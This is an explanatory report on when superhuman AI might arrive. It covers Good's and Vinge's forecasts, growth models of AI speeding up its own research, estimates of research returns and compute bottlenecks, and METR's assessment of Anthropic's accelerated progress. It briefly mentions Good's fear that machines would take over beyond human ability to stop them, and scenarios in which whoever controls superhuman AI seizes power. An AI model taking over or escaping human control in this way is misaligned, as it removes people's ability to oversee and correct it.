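# Superhuman AI before mid-century: the arguments about when it arrives, who controls it, and what happens to work and democracy

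## The claims and where they came from

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that does nearly all intellectual work better than people do. No such system exists in late 2026, but many researchers and company heads expect one within years or decades. By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI developers, had all predicted human-level AI within five years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. *AI 2027* also predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution did.

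Many of the writers who expect superhuman AI also make claims about power, work and government, each building on the one before. They argue that AI better than humans at nearly everything could exist before about 2050. Whoever builds it first, even by a small margin, could then decide who holds power. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply, nobody has a reason to pay most people for their labour. Liberal democracy (government by competitive elections, with individual rights and limits on those in power) then loses its basis, because states no longer need their citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. This last argument is best known from the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

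The later claims, about power, work and democracy, depend on superhuman AI existing at some point, but not on when it arrives. If it arrives in 2090, the same arguments will apply then.

The claim about a small lead also needs a reason why rivals cannot catch up. The usual reason is that AI speeds up its own improvement, so a head start of a few months grows into a gap that nobody closes. Someone can accept a very early date for superhuman AI and still doubt this. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI in 2027 that can replace the best human AI researchers. Yet the group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also says that China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and maybe the finished model. After such a theft, the leader's advantage may not last long enough to be decisive.

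The claim about work does not depend on a single company or state controlling superhuman AI. Twenty equal suppliers would push wages down at least as much as one would, and probably more, because competition would lower the price of machine labour. The claim does depend on the machines being cheap as well as capable, and on employers using them. The claim about democracy can rest on either the claim about control or the claim about work, so refuting one of them would not be enough to refute it. Its usual form starts from people whose labour nobody needs, but a single dominant company or state could also end competitive elections in a country where most people still had jobs.

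### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, wrote down much of the chain of claims between 1959 and 1965. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which people would no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to utopia or to extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

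Soon afterwards, Good (1962) put a year on it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessing 1978, "for what it is worth". He reasoned that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than a baby. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected unemployment, because the main machines would design efficient low-grade robots. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would connect themselves into one, which he called "a possible route to world government". He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. So he saw that ownership would matter, though he did not describe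 a race that the first builder wins.

Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He also thought that human-level and superhuman machines would arrive close together, because if anyone could build a machine with ordinary intellectual abilities, double the money would probably buy ultraintelligence. That passage appears in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, which also describes how Good changed his mind.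 The 1965 paper had opened by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he believed international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, quoted Good's definition and date, then offered a date of his own. He had first published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and he presented the full essay ten years later at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The essay opens by predicting that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge admitted that enthusiasts had been saying much the same for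 the previous thirty years, so he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge relied mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he acknowledged that nobody knew how much hardware a mind needs. At a workshop in 1992, some participants had estimated that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, so the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. In that case, he wrote, the singularity (his word for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence takes over progress) might never come.

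The same essay has early forms of the other claims. Vinge argued that the competitive advantage of automation, whether economic, military or artistic, is so compelling that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He expected "true technological unemployment", with productive work left to a smaller and smaller elite. He mentioned government only in an aside, borrowed from a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler about nanotechnology, that governments might decide they no longer need citizens. The aside comes in a discussion of human extinction, and Vinge did not develop it into an argument about democracy.

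Both of Good's dates, 1978 and the end of the twentieth century, passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, when ChatGPT was already spreading but no machine could outdo people in all areas. His outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed, and the AI Futures Project's current forecasts fall well before then. All of its forecasters now expect what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

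The old failures should count somewhat against the new dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, describe a "moving horizon" in past predictions: forecasters tended to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they made the forecast, although the dataset behind this finding is small. But Good was guessing and Vinge was extrapolating from hardware, whereas the 2026 forecast relies most heavily on an estimate, which may be wrong, of how much existing AI systems are speeding up research at one company.

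### What is supposed to arrive, and when

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as humans. This is close to the definition in OpenAI's founding charter, but Sarma and colleagues describe eight related definitions in use. One depends on whether a system can set and pursue its own goals. Another, "transformative AI", depends on the size of a system's effects, which must match those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, regardless of what the system can do. A third scores systems on ten domains of human cognition. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57 percent on that scale.

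Superintelligence is a higher bar than these, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Surveys of researchers mostly ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Forecasts of any of these often depend on computing power, or compute. Developers use training compute to build a model and experiment compute to test research ideas.

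Experts' dates for superhuman AI can differ by decades depending on how the question defines it. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when HLMI would be feasible, and asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called full automation of labour. The two questions look nearly equivalent, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years, and its cause remains unknown. The second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation look harder. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

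Some respondents may also have misread the question about occupations. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people took it to be about adoption, although both questions told them to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when their summary says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Elsewhere they separate three events to avoid such confusion. A capability exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use that capability in common products and workflows. Transformation begins when the effects show up at scale in productivity, employment or the balance of power between countries.

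The gaps between these events can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Very capable AI might also help with its own deployment. Still, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

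The claims in the chain depend on different events. The prediction of superhuman AI before 2050 is only about whether the capability exists. A decisive lead might require only that capability, because a company or government could use a system in secret before anyone else had it. People lose their economic value only after employers use the machines on a large scale, and the usual argument about democracy depends on the transformation being well under way. So even if the predicted date is right, the claims about work and democracy could come true much later, or fail because people change laws and institutions in the meantime.

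### What AI can do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Both are Millennium Prize problems, and in 2023 the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues had expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a problem of that kind. AI is also speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates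 that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. In policy research, language models drafted most of the RAND study in late 2025, though its human authors had to correct errors, including citations to papers that did not exist. These achievements fall short of doing every task, and AI may remain "jagged", as Sarma and colleagues put it, exceptional in some fields while it struggles in others.

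### The kinds of evidence

Much of the case for the chain is theoretical. A formal model can show what follows if AI speeds up AI research by a certain amount, or if machines can replace workers in every task. It can also show which assumption the result depends on most, but not whether that assumption is true. There are now measurements of the speed-up from inside AI companies, but they cover only the present, come from few firms and depend partly on what staff say about their own productivity. Forecasters can get dates by extrapolating such measurements, as Vinge did with hardware, but the dates are reliable only if the trend continues.

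History is the main check on the claims about power and democracy. It can show how long technological leads lasted, how much they benefited those who had them, and how governments changed when they needed more or fewer of their people. Every historical comparison is partial, because no earlier technology could replace human thought in general. Researchers can check the claims about work against payroll records and workplace experiments, which can detect how existing AI affects hiring, wages and output. This evidence is much less informative about machines that could do everything, and an effect may take years to appear in it.

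Surveys are relevant to several of the claims. They show how much informed people agree and how quickly they change their minds, but the people who know the technology best have no special skill in prediction. Grace and colleagues note that their own respondents are experts in AI research but not in forecasting it.

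## The theory of AI that speeds up its own development

The usual explanation of how superhuman AI could arrive soon, and how one developer could get far ahead of the others, is that AI will do the AI research. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass every person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

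Good's definition leaves open whether anyone will build such a machine, and few people would dispute that design is intellectual work. But his conclusion also needs two assumptions that he did not state. First, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the design step has to repeat, with the first machine building a second, the second a third, and so on. Second, the improvements must stay large enough. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, and each later percentage improvement is half the one before. Every machine then designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, yet none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.

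The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity*, dividing it into three steps: there will be AI of roughly human level, then AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and then AI++, which is far more intelligent. Each step holds "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. In a reply to commentators, Chalmers (2012) gave a loose timescale, describing the conclusion as superintelligence "within centuries".

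The argument depends mostly on its last step, from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supported this step with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis rules out the series of shrinking improvements described above. Chalmers thought that denying it was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and he expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

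Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, complained in an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers had presented the argument in a talk without defining AI, AI+ or AI++. The complaint has some force, because "proportionate" means little without an agreed unit of intelligence, and none exists. Recent versions of the argument mostly avoid the problem by measuring how efficiently AI uses computing power. Ord notes that this makes them models of a "labour explosion", in which AI workers become more numerous but not necessarily more intelligent. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also research ways to make AI more intelligent.

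### The growth model

These models usually hold hardware fixed and estimate how fast AI could improve its own software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else that makes AI better without more compute. They build on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that model, two things slow progress. Ideas get harder to find, because researchers take the easy ones first. Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles their progress. A feedback loop counteracts both effects, because if software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

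Whether the loop makes progress speed up or slow down depends on r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1.2, each doubling of software needs about 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled and does research twice as fast, so the new doubling takes only 1.78 ÷ 2, or 0.89, times as long, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

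| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| Fifth doubling | 39 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 174 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| All ten (about 1,000-fold) | 53 years | 10 years | 6 years |

If A is the level of software and R is research effort, Jones's equation is dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β). The parameter λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate work, β is larger when ideas get harder to find more quickly, and δ sets the overall pace. Once AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, which means that r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. The simple doubling formula assumes that λ is 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion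 be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a fuller version, in which each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Here p is smaller if researchers duplicate more work or depend more on compute, and for a given r, a smaller p makes progress change speed more gradually. If r is 1.2 and p is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.94.

With r at 1.2 and p at 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a little over nine years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects software to improve without limit, and he shows that the result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, AI improves in rounds, because developers have to build and test each system before it can help with the next. If a round can never take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and AI cannot become infinitely capable however much each round adds, though it can still improve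 faster than exponentially. Training is the slowest part of many rounds, and the largest runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*.

Davidson and Houlden instead assume that software efficiency has a ceiling, so r falls as AI approaches the best possible use of its chips. They guess that the ceiling is between a million and ten quadrillion times the efficiency of the first AI that can do all AI research. They estimate a 60 percent chance that such AI would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Part of the speedup would come from a jump at the start, when a huge AI workforce takes over from a few thousand people. They think this jump would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median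 of 8. It could happen even if r were below 1, but progress would then be very fast only for a while before slowing down. Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

### Estimates of r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provided the best-known evidence that research gets harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that steady progress has needed ever-increasing research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. This is compatible with an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than research gets harder. Even when r is 1.2, research gets harder, and a fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress.

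Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both double every year, r is about 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this method to several areas of AI and computer science. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, presented a new estimate alongside earlier ones, including those of Erdil and colleagues (2024) and of Ho and Whitfill (2025).

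| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

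Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Which side of 1 the true value falls on matters a great deal, as the doubling times above show. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results, assumed that AI had taken over all the research, and started from a doubling time of 4.5 months. In their calculation, progress became ten times as fast after about 17 months, so advances that now take a year would take about five weeks. This timetable looks somewhat too fast. The averages imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6, but the standard model allows at most 2, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With that limit and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

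Much of the uncertainty about r comes from measuring how fast AI's efficiency grows. Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate divides the logarithm of annual efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold, by the logarithm of annual growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. But the efficiency figure pools four estimates that range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold. Using only the lowest would make r about 0.1, and using only the highest would make it about 1.4. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that work equally well on small and large models. Most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale, so they might have been much smaller if developers had not kept adding compute. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that estimates from a period of rapidly growing compute may be too high for a period when compute is fixed.

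Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of them leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools for AI agents. They also convert progress into a number of researchers, although many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the researchers named on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction. Economists have tested this kind of model on inputs that grew by a few percent a year, so it may not hold when the workforce grows a hundredfold.

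Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI does all the research, and instead lets it do a growing share of research tasks but never all of them. An explosion then requires rapid growth in both that share and AI's efficiency at the tasks it can already do. Without growth in the share, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research, and if efficiency doesn't improve too, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli finds that efficiency is more likely to fall short. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli says the inputs are too uncertain to treat this as the probability of an explosion.

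Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs, in which they include compute, have each roughly tripled every year. In their model, for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. They calculate that the increase is about 9 percent for recent systems, based on company staff's reports of their own productivity, and think it is rising.

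### Whether AI researchers would run out of compute

The main objection to the theory is that AI researchers would need compute to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same experiments to finish.

The strength of this objection depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, enough compute for 100 experiments a month, and a research output we set at 100. AI then gives it the equivalent of 1,000 researchers but no more compute. Output stays at 100 if every idea needs its own experiment, but rises if researchers can use the extra time to choose and design experiments better. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input cannot replace the other at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, output rises to 182 at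 an elasticity of 0.5, 316 at 1, and 433 at 2. With compute fixed, any elasticity below 1 also puts a ceiling on output. At 0.5, that ceiling is 200, however many researchers the company adds.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a software-only explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above 1, again provided that r exceeds 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the requirement is stricter, because extra labour has less effect on output. If it is below 1, the ceiling stops AI labour from sustaining an explosion, unless each software improvement makes the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this exception fairly implausible.

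They then estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. On this measure, the elasticity was 2.58, high enough for an explosion.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so much that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra AI researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

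The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right, with just 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute most companies spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what they spent on training. This was OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but both results could be wrong if it changed over time. The result that counts near-frontier experiments is especially vulnerable because the assumption fixes the number of those experiments in advance.

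Eth and Davidson reply to the objection by arguing that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. This does not help in Whitfill and Wu's second model, where better algorithms stretch the compute for training and for experiments equally. The frontier advances, and an experiment near it takes the same share of the chips as before. The reply is more convincing if researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If they could extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. A fixed factor of a thousand would raise the ceiling without removing it, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would keep raising it. Researchers already make some predictions from very small models, as Chan and colleagues point out, although small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

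Davidson and Houlden take a middle position. They assume an elasticity of 1 and lower r to allow for the dependence on compute, and their median is still 1.2. Even with a low elasticity, there could still be a burst of progress before research reached the ceiling. Compute would probably keep growing, since more capable AI earns money that companies can spend on chips. But building chip factories and data centres takes years, so this loop would be slower than one that runs through software alone.

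An experiment inside an AI company could settle more of this than further analysis of old spending data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. They admit this would be expensive, and propose using AI labour instead of human labour to lower the cost.

### Whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields

Good's machine was better than people at everything from the start. The current theory needs only AI that is good at AI research. That makes the feedback loop easier to start, but a system could become superhuman at improving algorithms without becoming superintelligent.

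One of the models by Cunningham and colleagues separates narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while each improvement added less and less to AI's usefulness outside that research.

The most likely cause would be a shortage of data. An AI system that changes a training program can quickly test whether the change helped. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where progress may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world. Even a brilliant AI biologist would have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. Existing text cannot fill the gap for long, because the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human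 experts may also struggle to produce useful examples for systems that already outperform them.

A similar problem could arise within AI research. AI may be much better at work that is easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, than at work that is hard to check, such as designing new kinds of model. If the easily checked work accounts for half the cost of producing a model, eliminating that cost only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls unless AI also learns to do the work that is hard to check.

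But AI research might produce a general solution to the shortage of data. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that discovers algorithms that can learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. Such a discovery would help in every field, including those where data arrive slowly. Even so, they think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, with AI solving long-standing mathematical problems while messier subjects lag behind. AI's recent mathematical proofs are consistent with this view, since a computer can check each step.

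A long delay between narrow and broad superhuman ability would matter most for the claim that machines will take over nearly all work, because so many jobs depend on slow feedback from people and physical things. It would matter less for the claim about power, because a government might need little more than superhuman cyber ability to gain a large advantage over its rivals. Chan and colleagues name cyber operations and mathematics as fields where AI could become superhuman long before it did so generally.

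## Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research

The growth models above describe what happens once AI does all or nearly all AI research. No company has reached that point, but AI does a growing share of the work at the leading developers, and outsiders have begun to measure how much faster those developers are improving their models. The fullest attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), on which METR bases its estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

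### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working inside Anthropic, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined company data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Some of the data concerned models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to those models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI but did not pay it. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

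Most of the evidence that METR could publish is a trend in test scores. Any single test stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, so the research group Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine many tests into one score. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if nobody has run both on the same tests. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes unreleased models. METR found that AECI scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

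The 95 percent confidence interval around that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's figure of "around twice" is therefore a judgement that also draws on other evidence, and METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Most of the team shared this judgement.

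When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In a post added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after the assessment, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may have benefited a year later than OpenAI from reasoning training, which rewards models for solving problems step by step. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and nobody credited OpenAI's earlier acceleration to AI agents, which were too weak at the time. The delay would also help to explain the lower figure for all developers, because the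 industry's earlier trend already included OpenAI's faster progress.

Part of the rise could be a single jump. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a one-off jump, with no lasting change of pace, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a larger model than its predecessors. The unreleased models count against this, because their scores continue along the steeper line. But another pseudonymous writer replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also matched it quite well.

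METR is less certain about what caused the acceleration than about how large it was. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff as a whole had no consensus.

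Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers accelerate. METR could still publish its main conclusions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check that conclusion either.

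Anthropic's estimate was similar, though its public wording was more cautious. In a public report that August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but also found it plausible that it had already passed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

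### From doubled progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast. She wanted to know the labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective speed of human researchers. Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

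In Cotra's model, a system's overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add together. If each used to supply half of the growth and training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it comes from AI.

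Software progress needs both researchers and compute for their experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, which makes the pace of software progress proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). She also assumes that experiment compute has stayed on its earlier trend, so labour has to account for the whole increase in pace. Because of the square root, labour has to grow by the square of that increase, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

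Her last adjustment raises the figure further. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic cannot hire fast enough to compensate, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She thinks it may have reached about 10 after several months of this, but stresses that the number is very uncertain. An uplift of 10 would mean that each researcher does everything, including reading, thinking and typing, ten times faster, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

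The result depends heavily on the assumption about experiment compute, which Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute that Anthropic spends on experiments. Tadepalli thinks faster growth in experiment compute is extremely likely, because each extra chip becomes more valuable when researchers are more productive, so a sensible company would give them more chips. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experiment compute were at twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI.

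The table shows the labour uplift needed for software to improve two or three times as fast. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| | Software 2 times as fast | Software 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's weights, experiment compute on trend | 4 | 9 |
| Cotra's weights, experiment compute at twice its trend | 2 | 4.5 |
| Greenblatt's weights, experiment compute on trend | 3.5 | 7.4 |
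| Greenblatt's weights, experiment compute at twice its trend | 2.0 | 4.2 |

Changing the weights alters the answer modestly, while doubling experiment compute roughly halves it. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli assumed that Anthropic had raised its experiment compute in proportion to the uplift from AI, and calculated that AI's share of the acceleration would then drop below 50 percent. The assumption rests on an argument about incentives, since Anthropic has not published how much compute its experiments use. Chips are also scarce, so a company that wants twice as many may be unable to get them. And if Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI would still be an indirect cause of the extra progress.

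The answer also affects the argument about bottlenecks. At an elasticity of 0.5, as in the earlier example, extra labour can at most double output. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that labour has already produced about a twofold speed-up, which rules out the strongest claims that compute holds research back. But if much of the speed-up came from additional experiment compute, it is much weaker evidence that labour can replace experiments. Davidson changed his view on this point only slightly, because a shortage of compute could still limit research later.

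### Staff surveys and controlled trials

Anthropic staff have used emoji reactions to vote in informal Slack polls on how much the company's best internal model speeds up their own work. In October 2026 the average answer was about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate of 10. The self-reports have risen quickly. In an Anthropic survey in March 2026 the median was 4, and an earlier company document gave a median of 2 and a mean above 3 for heavy users, according to the pseudonymous commenter wunan, who suspected that even those figures were inflated.

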